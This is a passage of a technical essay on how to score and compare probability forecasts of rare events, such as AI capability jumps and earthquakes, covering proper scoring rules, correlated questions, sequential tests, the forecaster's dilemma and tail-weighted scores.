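Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a reason to abandon the score. He gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and two forecasts, 0 and 1 in 400. The Brier score favours the zero forecast on average, although it rules out something that does happen and the other is what Jewson calls a reasonably good attempt. He recommends ranking forecasts by the probability they gave to the whole record, which is the same as ranking them by total log score. He acknowledges that his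 argument rests on intuition. He also wrongly writes that the likelihood favours the non-zero forecast in every sample. In a sample without events it favours zero, as any strictly proper score does, and in his example 37% of samples of 1,000 windows contain no events.

The log score doesn't reward alarmists on average, even though it punishes low forecasts severely when an event occurs. If the true probability is 2%, a forecaster who says 8% loses 0.034 per window in expected log score, while one who says 0.5%, also wrong by a factor of four, loses only 0.013. A forecaster would have to say about 0.14%, which is too low by a factor of fourteen, to lose as much as the one who says 8%.

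The best score for costly rare events depends on the decisions people will base on the forecasts. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying whenever the probability of the event is above 1%, so a reader of the 2% forecast buys it and a reader of the 0.5% forecast doesn't. The Brier score amounts to averaging the resulting losses over all ratios of cost to preventable loss, from 0 to 100%, with equal weight. The two forecasts lead to different decisions in only 1.5% of that range. The log score gives a ratio c the weight 1/[c(1 − c)], which is about 51 at 2% and 4 at 50%. *Who has the best probabilities?* derives the same weights from the curvature of the two scores.

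When a cheap precaution could prevent a catastrophe, the relevant cost ratios are all close to zero, which favours the log score. Serafini and colleagues also suggest this score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

Because of this sensitivity, a single event can decide the whole ranking. One event puts a forecast of 0.1% ahead of a forecast of 0.0001% by 6.9 points, and it takes about 6,900 quiet windows to cancel that lead. Mistakes in recording outcomes therefore become a serious problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates of 1 to 5% in one automated system for resolving questions. If the true probability is 0.1% and 1% of answers are recorded wrongly in either direction,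 about ten of every eleven recorded events never happened. The paper also shows that, when errors of this kind are constant, forecasters can get a better log score by keeping their forecasts away from 0 and 1, even if they believe something more extreme.

*Who has the best probabilities?* describes an alternative rule that treats the two outcomes differently. An earthquake forecaster who states p scores 1 − p in every window, plus ln p if an earthquake occurs. If the true probability is q, the expected score is 1 − p + q ln p, which is highest at p = q, so the rule is proper. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score in every window by almost 0.1, but it cuts the ln p penalty in an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. But for small p, −p is nearly the same as ln(1 − p), so this rule is essentially a more convenient form of the log score, and comparing forecasts of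 2% and 0.5% still takes about 1,440 windows.

Neither score gives much weight to rare events when a contest mixes them with ordinary ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and says 50% on the other questions, for an average Brier score of −0.125. A second forecaster gives the base rate on the rare events but scores −0.15 instead of −0.25 on the other questions, for a better average of about −0.099. The log score narrows the gap but keeps the same order. If the second forecaster reaches −0.15 with well-calibrated forecasts of 18% and 82%, the first forecaster's log score is −0.347 and the second's is −0.338. A contest meant to identify people who are good at forecasting AI jumps would have to report scores on the jump questions separately.

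### The earthquake study

Seismologists routinely have to rank forecasts of rare events. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, runs contests between forecasting models and has ranked them with the parimutuel gambling score, which Serafini and colleagues proved improper.

The reason lies in how the score pays out. If p̄ is the average of all the forecasts for a cell of the map, a model that states p receives p/p̄ − 1 if an earthquake occurs and (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if none does. The rewards add up to zero, so one model's gain is the others' loss. With true probability q, the expected reward is

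(p − p̄)(q − p̄) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The second factor and the denominator are the same for every model. The expected rewards therefore rank the models from lowest forecast to highest if the truth lies below the average forecast, and from highest to lowest if it lies above. With two models, the average is the midpoint between the forecasts, so the forecast closer to the truth ranks first. With three or more, the average can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest forecasts, and the model closest to the truth may rank in the middle.

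For example, suppose the true probability is 2% and three models forecast 0.5%, 2% and 20%. The average forecast is 7.5%, and the models' expected rewards are 0.055, 0.044 and −0.099. The 0.5% model beats the correct 2% model because the 20% forecast raises the average. If the third forecast had been 1%, the average would have been about 1.2% and the 2% model would have come first. A forecaster who knows that the others are too high therefore gains by forecasting less than it believes, and the advantage of moving away from the other forecasts grows with the number of entrants.

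Seismologists have also used the score to compare each model separately with a reference model. This fails as well. If the true probability is 0.1% and the reference model's forecast is 0.4%, a forecast of 0% has the highest expected reward.

Serafini and colleagues also wanted a ranking method that could leave two models unranked. They first use the number of events to calculate a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the true probability. This interval is based on exact binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. They then put its two ends into the formula for the mean score difference, which gives an interval for that difference. If the whole interval lies above zero, they prefer the first model, and if it all lies below zero, they prefer the second. Otherwise they express no preference.

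Their main example is the comparison mentioned earlier, of 0.1% per cell with a third of that over 10,000 cells, in which fewer than two earthquakes favour the lower forecast. A preference for the higher one takes more than 12 earthquakes under the Brier score and more than 11 under the log score. The probabilities of each verdict are:

| True probability | Score | No preference | Prefers the right forecast | Prefers the wrong forecast |
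|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Brier or log | 85% | 15% | under 0.01% |

Ten thousand outcomes are usually too few to separate two forecasts that differ by a factor of three, though the result rarely favors the wrong one. By the formula used earlier, the log score would need about 40,000 cells for 80% power when the higher forecast is right. The gambling score with a reference forecast of 0.5% produces a winner much more often but is much less reliable. When the true probability is 0.1%, it ranks the wrong forecast higher a third of the time and almost never ranks the right one higher.

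A second exercise used probabilities that vary from place to place. The researchers treated a real five-year forecast for Italy, with 8,993 cells, as the truth and compared it with versions multiplied by a constant. On average, the Brier score ranked a forecast whose probabilities were a thousand times too low above one whose probabilities were four times too high, and the log score did the opposite. The researchers also used simulations to test the usual bell-curve intervals for the score difference. For the log score, intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so 88% to 96% of the time. For the Brier score, the intervals were too unreliable to use, because when there are only a few rare events, the possible score differences fall into separate clusters.

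### Correlated questions count as fewer

Someone without thousands of years to wait might ask many questions about AI at once. This helps only if the answers are sufficiently independent. For n yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability q and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the number of events is

nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The outcomes therefore provide only as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this effective number for repeated answers from an AI model, but the algebra holds for any such outcomes. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

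Suppose a hundred questions about AI achievements each have a 2% chance of a yes within the year. Half of that probability comes from a single breakthrough, which has a 1% chance of occurring and would make every answer yes. The other half comes from causes specific to each question. The correlation between any two answers is then about 0.49, so the hundred questions are equivalent to about two independent ones. Even with a hundred new questions every year, and each year independent of the others, it would take about 720 years to reach the equivalent of 1,440 independent windows.

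*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula round to find how many outcomes one must collect for an effective number n₀:

n = n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ)

For n₀ = 1,440, a correlation of 0.0005 raises the number of questions needed to about 5,100. At a correlation of 0.0007, no number would be enough.

Real questions are rarely all correlated to the same degree. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) consider events that fall into blocks. If each block contains b events that always turn out alike, m events are worth only m/b independent ones. For looser kinds of dependence, they prove that a suitably designed contest will, with high probability, choose a forecaster close to the best if the number of events grows in proportion to b². This worst-case guarantee is of little use for rare events because it doesn't account for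 how little the scores vary when events are rare. In the 2% example, where two forecasters' expected Brier scores differ by 0.000225, the theorem needs about 35 billion events to guarantee an 80% chance of success, even when b is 1.

Frongillo and colleagues also describe a case in which more questions from the same period don't help. Every event has the same probability, either 1/4 or 3/4, and nobody knows which. The correct forecast is 1/2, but over many events a forecaster who says 1/2 loses to a rival who happened to pick the right value. The same could happen with AI progress. Suppose one year in ten has a breakthrough, and the chance of a yes on each question is 11% in those years and 1% in the others. An honest forecaster says 2%, but in nine years out of ten, someone who says 1% will probably score better, however many questions there are.

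Paleka and colleagues point out that a ranking also rewards gambling when the outcomes share a cause. A system predicting US politics in 2025 from the vantage point of 2024 could have assumed one winner of the presidential election and based every other answer on that guess. If enough systems enter, the top-ranked one is likely to have bet confidently on the right candidate.

Published comparisons treat this problem differently. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, assumes in its statistical tests that questions are independent. The paper acknowledges that this could overstate confidence in its conclusions, but suggests that the variety of its topics and sources lessens the concern. That variety may be smaller than it appears, since Paleka and colleagues show that 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation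 and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that earlier automated question sets drew on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited their diversity. Metaculus weighted its questions differently when it compared ten professional forecasters with the best AI system in one of its tournaments. The professionals had the better log score on 122 shared questions, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079).

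Correlation between events is less of a problem when questions are asked one after another. If forecasters can revise their probabilities after each outcome, a forecast for next year takes this year's result into account. The deviations of the scores from their expected values are then uncorrelated, even if the events are correlated.

### Checking the scores as they arrive

The sample sizes above assume that someone chooses n in advance and looks at the result once. People who follow AI forecasts look every year, and may announce a winner as soon as the gap seems large enough. With an ordinary 5% test, this greatly increases the chance of a false verdict, because a gap produced by luck could pass the test's threshold at any of those looks.

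The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Suppose one forecaster says a, the other says b, and b is the true probability. In the next window, an event multiplies the ratio in favour of a by a/b, and a quiet window multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − b). The expected multiplier is

b × a/b + (1 − b) × (1 − a)/(1 − b) = a + (1 − a) = 1

So the ratio does not grow on average when b is right. A result Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. In the comparison of 2% with 0.5%, each event multiplies the ratio by four, so three events within the first 79 windows are enough to reach 20 in favour of 2%. Reaching 20 in favour of 0.5% takes 198 windows without an event.

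This test checks whether one forecaster's probabilities are exactly right in every window, but a reader usually wants to know which forecaster is better on average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives a method for calculating a range for the average difference in expected scores and updating it after each outcome. With 95% probability, every one of these ranges contains the true value for its time, so an observer can stop whenever they like. The method makes no assumption about how the true probabilities change, which matters for AI, where they are not expected to stay constant.

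Older methods have stricter requirements. Serafini and colleagues suggest handling clustered earthquakes with the Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for correlation between successive score differences but needs a sample size fixed in advance and a process whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A more recent test by Henzi and Ziegel can also be stopped at any time, but it tests the claim that one forecaster is at least as good in every window. Choe and Ramdas point out that rejecting this claim shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point.

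Choe and Ramdas applied their method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds had the better average Brier score, and from about the 10,000th game onwards the whole confidence range for the difference favored them. Baseball produces thousands of games a year with fairly even odds, so ranking forecasters on a yearly question about a 2% event would take far longer. The main theorems cover only bounded scores, which excludes the log score unless forecasters agree never to go below some minimum probability. For unbounded scores, Choe and Ramdas offer a rescaled score and a method that is valid only approximately, in large samples.

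### Testing one forecaster or comparing two

All these methods compare forecasters with each other. We can also test a single forecaster by checking whether the outcomes are plausible under their stated probabilities. A forecaster who gives a jump a 20% chance each year fails at the 5% level after 14 years without one, and a forecaster who says 2% fails after 149 years. One who says 0.1% fails if a jump occurs within the first 51 years.

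Forecasters who want to pass such tests can do so without knowing anything about the process they are forecasting. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that choosing forecasts partly at random can achieve good calibration in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. Calibration can be uninformative even without such tricks. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one of the hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster knows more but has worse calibration, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. Comparing the probabilities they gave the winner shows the second forecaster's advantage, since that probability was ten times higher.

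*On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) therefore proposes testing which of two forecasters is better informed, instead of whether a single forecaster is right. The test can favor either forecaster or be inconclusive. It uses the likelihood ratio, as does Neyman and Pearson's classical test for choosing between two hypotheses, but it treats both forecasters alike instead of making one the default. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) sets out three conditions for a fair comparison and proves that essentially only this kind of test meets them. If the two sets of forecasts differ enough, the test identifies the informed expert with any desired reliability within some fixed, finite time. That condition is hard to meet for rare events, because forecasts of 0.1% and 2% are almost the same in any single year.

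A comparison also covers only the forecasters who took part. If the true chance of a jump were 10% a year, a contest between forecasts of 0.1% and 2% would soon put the 2% forecaster far ahead. Only testing the 2% forecast on its own against the outcomes would show that it is too low. At 10% a year, the expected number of jumps in fifty years is five, but the chance of five or more at 2% a year is about 0.3%.

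## Judging forecasters only by the extreme events that happened

After an extreme event, people pay attention to those who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines from the financial crisis, among them "Dr. Doom" in the New York Times and "He told us so" in the Guardian. Forecasters can also be punished for failing to predict an event. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Yet the estimated chance of a large earthquake there, just before it struck, was about 0.1%, so a forecaster who had stated exactly that probability would have looked just as wrong.

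If evaluators score forecasters only on the occasions when an extreme event happened, someone who always predicts extremes beats someone who reports the true probabilities. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

### Why always predicting the extreme wins

Under any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, whichever of two forecasts gave the event the higher probability scores better when the event happens. If evaluators keep only the occasions on which it happened, a forecast of 100% therefore gets the best score, whatever the true probability was.

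Suppose there are a hundred possible events, each with a true probability of 2%, and two of them happen. One forecaster gives every event a 2% chance, and another gives every event 90%.

| Forecast | Brier score, two events only | Brier score, all 100 questions | Log score, two events only | Log score, all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.960 | −0.020 | −3.91 | −0.10 |
| 90% | −0.010 | −0.794 | −0.11 | −2.26 |

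The 90% forecaster wins easily on the two events and loses by a wide margin on the full list.

A milder version of the practice keeps every question but gives more weight to those where the event happened. Let the weight be w₁ for a yes and w₀ for a no. The expected weighted score is

w₁q S(p, 1) + w₀(1 − q) S(p, 0)

Dividing by w₁q + w₀(1 − q), which does not depend on the forecast, turns this into the ordinary expected score for an event with the probability

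q* = w₁q / [w₁q + w₀(1 − q)]

The expected value of a proper score is highest at the true probability, so the expected weighted score is highest at q*, which differs from q unless the weights are equal or the event is certain to happen or certain not to. If a yes counts ten times as much as a no, the best forecast for a 2% event is 17%. If w₀ is zero, the best forecast is again 100%. The same formula applies to impatient forecasters, who also value a yes more than a no.

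The argument carries over to forecasts of a quantity. If g is the true density and evaluators multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the best density to state is

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

Lerch and colleagues credit this result to Gneiting and Ranjan's *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011). For example, Cotra gave time horizons above 40 hours a 20% chance. If evaluators scored forecasts only when the time horizon turned out to be above 40 hours, Cotra would have done better to put all the probability above 40 hours.

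### A simulated extremist and real economic forecasts

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3, so the outcomes followed a standard normal distribution. A perfect forecaster saw the signal and stated the correct distribution around it. An unconditional forecaster did not see the signal and always stated the standard normal. An extremist saw the signal but added 2.5 to it every time. They scored all three forecasters on every outcome, and then only on outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%.

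| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.46 | −0.96 | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Unconditional | −0.57 | −1.48 | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −2.05 | −0.79 | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist ranks last when forecasters are scored on all outcomes but first when they are scored only on the top 5%. The ranking also reverses when each forecaster gives a single number. Because the signal explains only a third of the variance, the perfect forecaster's best guess exceeds 1.64 about 0.2% of the time, although 5% of outcomes exceed it. The extremist's guess exceeds 1.64 about 93% of the time, so the extremist appears to predict nearly every extreme outcome.

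The same thing can happen even when nobody exaggerates on purpose. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation one and four quarters ahead, from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 2011. The simplest model predicted each quantity from its own past values and assumed that the typical size of shocks stays the same. A second model let both the relationship to past values and the typical size of shocks change over time. The other two were versions of these that predicted growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates together.

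On all quarters, the flexible single-variable model had the best CRPS and the best log score for both quantities at both horizons. The researchers then kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the total in each case. For growth, the simplest model now came first on every measure. Four quarters ahead, the flexible model's log score fell to −3.32, the worst of the four, against −2.01 for the simplest model. For inflation, the constant-shock model with several variables came first on three of the four measures, although on all quarters it had been worse than the simplest model every time. (The paper's text names the simplest model as best for inflation too, but its own figures do not support this.)

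One likely reason is that models with constant shocks generally gave wider ranges, which put more probability on extremes. Chance may also have played a part, since a tenth of the sample is only about eleven quarters. Oddly, the restricted scores also make all four models appear to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

Human forecasters show a similar pattern. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, studied professional economists' forecasts in a Wall Street Journal survey and argued that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, six, had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5% against 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, made the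 most accurate forecasts in the last period of the data, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before. He had expected high inflation because a jeans maker was having trouble keeping up with demand for $250 jeans.

Denrell's conclusion that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence is too strong. The data cover three years of quarterly forecasts, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, and each forecast was a single number. Someone who sees a 20% chance of high inflation, when others see 2%, can only express this in a single best guess by exaggerating. A probability forecast lets them get credit for the 20% without claiming that high inflation is the most likely outcome.

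### Moving the weight from outcomes to thresholds

Several proper scores emphasise extremes without creating the dilemma. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS:

−∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

This is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(z) at each threshold z, where y is the actual result. Evaluators choose the weights in advance, so the Brier score at each threshold is multiplied by the same number whatever the result. The score therefore stays proper as long as no weight is negative.

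The usual weight for extremes is 1 at or above some high threshold r and 0 below it. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) gives a simple way to compute the score with this weight: move all the probability below r to r, move the result to r if it lies below r, and take the ordinary CRPS. When the result stays below r, a forecaster is still penalized for predicting an extreme, but receives no penalty if they gave no probability to values above r.

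The other two scores adapt the log score. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, introduced them after noting that a log score multiplied by a weight on the outcome favours forecasts with more probability in the chosen region. If f is the stated density and W = ∫ w(z)f(z) dz, with weights between 0 and 1, the scores are

conditional likelihood score = w(y) ln[f(y)/W]

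censored likelihood score = w(y) ln f(y) + [1 − w(y)] ln(1 − W)

When the weight switches from 0 to 1 at r, W is the probability the forecaster gave to the tail. The censored score for a result in the tail is the log of the forecaster's density at that result. For any other result, it is the log of the probability the forecaster gave to values below r. All results below r therefore count as one outcome, much like in the censored log score for dates.

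The conditional score divides by W, which removes the advantage of putting more probability in the tail but also removes any penalty for getting that total probability wrong, as Holzmann and Klar (2017) point out in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*. Two forecasters who give a jump 0.1% and 20% would receive the same score if they agreed on how large it would be. Holzmann and Klar fix this by adding a proper score for whether the result falls in the tail. Adding the log score gives the censored score.

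Ferro (2017) says in *Ensemble verification and extreme events* that evaluators should ask how well someone forecasts whether the outcome will exceed the threshold and, if it does, how well they forecast its value. When the only question is whether a jump happens, there is no value to forecast, so the censored score becomes the ordinary log score. To fix the problem for yes-or-no questions, evaluators therefore only need to score every question, including those where the answer was no.

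Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasts that name a single number, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) gives one. For median forecasts, evaluators can raise any forecast or result below the threshold r to r, then use minus the absolute error as the score. An analyst who always names an extreme then loses points in every ordinary period.

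### What the weighted scores achieve

In the simulation, the weighted scores rank the forecasters correctly again. With the threshold at 1.64, the threshold-weighted CRPS is −0.018 for the perfect forecaster, −0.019 for the unconditional one and −0.575 for the extremist. The censored likelihood scores, in the same order, are −0.164, −0.204 and −2.205. In the economic data, the flexible single-variable model again scores better in most comparisons. Its threshold-weighted CRPS for high inflation one quarter ahead is −0.018, compared with −0.026 for the simplest model.

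Weather researchers also use these scores. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compares an AI weather model with a conventional one. It cites a case in which meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error.

However, a score close to zero, such as −0.001, doesn't show that a forecaster can predict a rare event. Ferro notes that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate q has an average Brier score of −q(1 − q), which approaches the perfect score of 0 as the event becomes rarer.

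Weighting a score toward the tail can make it harder to tell which of two forecasts is better there. Lerch and colleagues tested this by measuring power, the chance that a statistical test detects a real difference. In their first experiment, the data came from a standard normal distribution, and the rival forecast was a Student t distribution with the same mean and variance but heavier tails. They adjusted the sample size so that the expected number of observations in the tail was always five. At extreme thresholds, the unweighted log score had much higher power than any of the weighted scores.

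The Neyman-Pearson lemma explains why. If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, no test with the same error rate has more power than the likelihood ratio test on the complete data, which compares the forecasts' unweighted log scores. A score that ignores details below the threshold discards part of this evidence.

The researchers then designed a comparison that should favour weighting. It always used 100 observations and two imperfect forecasts that differed only for positive values. One forecast was an equal mixture of the truth and the rival forecast, which makes it better than the rival under any proper score. When the truth was normal and the rival had a heavy tail, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score favoured the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the truth had the heavy tail and the rival was normal, correct verdicts became rarer as the threshold rose,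 eventually falling to zero. With these two scores, wrong verdicts for the normal rival became more common.

Both results have the same cause. If the threshold lies above every value in the sample, the weighted scores depend only on how much probability each forecaster put above the threshold, and the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. In the first version, the better forecast also had the lighter tail, so some of the apparent gain in power may have come from this preference. In a year without an AI jump, the scores likewise favor the forecaster who gave a jump less probability.

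Holzmann and Klar reply that these experiments miss the purpose of weighting, which is to ignore mistakes outside the region of interest. In their example, the data are standard normal. One forecast is correct above zero but has too heavy a tail below it, and the other is its mirror image. The two are equally wrong over the whole range, so with 100 observations the ordinary log score favours the forecast with the correct upper half only about 2.5% of the time, by chance. The censored score favours it about 60% of the time once the threshold is above −0.5.

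This is an advantage when the threshold is near zero and about half the observations lie above it. It would help identify, say, someone who forecasts large AI advances well but routine benchmark scores badly. The example is less convincing at high thresholds, because the forecast that is correct in the upper tail also has the lighter tail there.

In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) prove that if only the tail matters and both hypotheses specify it completely, the most powerful test uses the censored likelihood score. A test based on the conditional score does not have this property. They also compared six methods for forecasting losses on the S&P 500, using 6,777 daily returns and regions that covered the worst 1% to 25% of days. For one-day-ahead forecasts, conditional scores left an average of 2.4 times as many methods in contention as censored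 scores did.

Even the most powerful test can have very little power when data are scarce. Stock market records include dozens of days in the worst 1%, but there are no AI jumps on record to test forecasts against. Until a result crosses the threshold, the censored score contains the same information as yearly yes-or-no forecasts, and it can still take centuries to tell apart forecasters who give different low probabilities. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) also notes that weighted scores with a fixed threshold miss some differences between tails, no matter how much data is collected.

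### People who "called" an AI advance

Fang, Denrell's co-author, extends their finding to people who foresee a disruptive technology. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions. AI has produced many startling advances in a short time, so there are many correct predictions that people could praise.

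Suppose that one forecaster had given a 20% probability, and another 2%, to a FrontierMath score above 90% before the end of 2026, an extreme outcome that has since happened. On this question alone, the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by ten to one. Now suppose that they had also given 20% and 2%, respectively, to each of thirty other startling advances that did not happen. If the questions are independent, the full record would be 44 times more probable under the 2% forecasts, so judging the two forecasters by the FrontierMath question alone would rank them in the wrong order.

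Praise therefore counts as evidence only if the list of questions was fixed before the answers were known. A list drawn up afterwards, as many lists of AI forecasts are, favours the advances that happened, which has the same effect as weighting scores by the outcome. If the list includes every advance that happened but only one in ten of those that didn't, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 2% chance is 17%, and a forecaster who says 17% will on average rank above one who honestly says 2%. Counting each listed advance that didn't happen ten times would correct the bias, but only if the compiler knows that one in ten was kept and did not choose them with the forecasts in mind.

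The wording of a prediction also has to be settled in advance, including the deadline and the standard of proof. "AI will transform mathematics" might refer to a benchmark score, a famous theorem or a change in how mathematicians work. If a prediction has five possible readings, each with an independent 2% chance of coming true, there is almost a 10% chance that an admirer can point to at least one that did. Without a deadline, a prediction can come true but never fail. A forecaster who wrote only that something "could" happen has given no probability to score.

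To judge a correct forecast, one needs to know what else the forecaster predicted and how many other people were making predictions. A person who makes fifty independent predictions, each with a 2% chance of coming true, has a 64% chance of getting at least one right. If 500 people each make one such prediction, about ten of them will be right without any special knowledge.

An evaluator can safely focus on bold forecasts by selecting them based on the forecast instead of the outcome. Lerch and colleagues point out that this causes no dilemma, because the forecasts exist before anyone knows the answers. For example, an evaluator could collect every advance that one forecaster gave a 20% chance and most others gave 2%. If there are forty such advances and the 20% forecasts are well calibrated, about eight should have happened.

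### When a hit is good evidence

The forecaster's dilemma is mainly a problem for outcomes that are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues reduced the noise in their simulation, the perfect forecaster scored best even when judged only on extreme outcomes, because the extremist's forecasts were now too high. Under the log score, the extremist outscores the perfect forecaster on the top 5% of outcomes only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance. If AI advances follow closely from what informed people can observe, such as computing power, forecasters who predicted the extreme advances are more likely to be the well-informed ones.

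The protection this gives depends on the size of the exaggeration. A forecaster who adds 0.5 to the signal instead of 2.5 would beat the perfect forecaster on the top 5% once noise exceeds about 12% of the variance. Moderate exaggeration can therefore still raise a forecaster's ranking where prediction is fairly easy, and it is harder to spot than constant predictions of upheaval.

A hit counts most when the forecaster rarely gives high probabilities. In the earlier yearly example, which compared forecasts of 2% and 0.1%, one hit outweighs more than a hundred failures. Nearly all the evidence in such a comparison comes from the hits, so leaving out a few dozen failures would hardly change the ranking.

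The conditional likelihood score is a proper way to score only the extreme events. It is zero whenever the result stays below the threshold, so it ignores uneventful years, yet a forecaster can't improve it by exaggerating the chance of a jump. Suppose two forecasters had each said in advance how long a time horizon would probably be if it exceeded 100 hours. One put 80% of the probability between 100 and 200 hours and the other put 20% there, each spreading it in the same way within that range. If the horizon then jumped to 150 hours, the first forecaster's conditional likelihood would be four times the second's, even if the first had thought a jump almost impossible and the second had expected one.

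## What no proper score can detect about the tail

Even scores weighted toward high thresholds can be almost equal for forecasts with very different tails. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) proved this for the CRPS and its weighted versions, and *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extended the result to every proper score. For any true distribution, a forecast can be badly wrong about the most extreme values and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

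### The theorem

The exact statement requires a way to compare the tails of two distributions, F and G. A distribution's upper endpoint is the lowest value that the quantity has no chance of exceeding, or infinity if there is none. F has a heavier tail than G if its upper endpoint is higher. When the endpoints are equal, F has the heavier tail if the ratio of the chance of exceeding x under F to the chance under G grows without limit as x approaches the endpoint. If this ratio instead settles at a positive number, F and G are "tail equivalent".

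Write E(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when B is the true distribution. Take any proper score with finite expected values, and a set of distributions that includes all mixtures of its members. Let G be the true distribution. If the set contains a distribution with a heavier tail than G, then for every positive number ε, however small, it also contains a forecast H that is not tail equivalent to G and satisfies

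E(G, G) − E(H, G) ≤ ε

Taillardat and colleagues also show that the CRPS can tie two forecasts that are wrong in opposite directions. In their example, the true chance of exceeding x is (1 + 0.1x)⁻¹⁰, and the true distribution has an expected CRPS of −0.58. A forecaster who states the square root of every such probability gives an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 a chance of 1 in 100, and scores −0.79. One who squares every probability gives that event a chance of 1 in 100 million, and scores −0.68. Taillardat and colleagues call these two forecasts indistinguishable, at around −0.7, which is too strong given their own formula. The formula does give an exact tie at −0.79 between the first forecaster and one who gives the same event a chance of about 1 in 30 trillion.

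### What it costs to add or omit a jump scenario

Brehmer and Strokorb prove the theorem by mixing two distributions. Let G describe AI progress without a jump, and let F be a jump scenario with a heavier tail. A forecaster who gives the scenario a weight of L states the mixture

M = (1 − L)G + LF

However small L is, F dominates M at extreme enough values, so M is not tail equivalent to G. It remains to show that M scores almost as well as G when G is true. Let D be the expected score lost by forecasting G when F is true:

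D = E(F, F) − E(G, F)

If M were the true distribution, forecasting M would do at least as well as forecasting G, because the score is proper. Under M, outcomes come from G with probability 1 − L and from F with probability L, so

(1 − L)E(M, G) + L E(M, F) ≥ (1 − L)E(G, G) + L E(G, F)

Moving the terms around gives

(1 − L)[E(G, G) − E(M, G)] ≤ L[E(M, F) − E(G, F)]

When F is true, M can't do better than F, so the bracket on the right is at most D. Dividing by 1 − L gives the cost of adding a false jump scenario:

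E(G, G) − E(M, G) ≤ D × L/(1 − L)

As L shrinks, this cost goes to zero, which proves the theorem.

The same steps give a bound for the opposite mistake. Suppose the jump scenario is real, so that M is true, and a forecaster leaves it out and states G. The expected loss is

E(M, M) − E(G, M) = (1 − L)[E(M, G) − E(G, G)] + L[E(M, F) − E(G, F)]

The first bracket is never positive, because G is the best forecast when G is true. The second bracket is again at most D. Omitting a real scenario therefore worsens the expected score by at most L × D.

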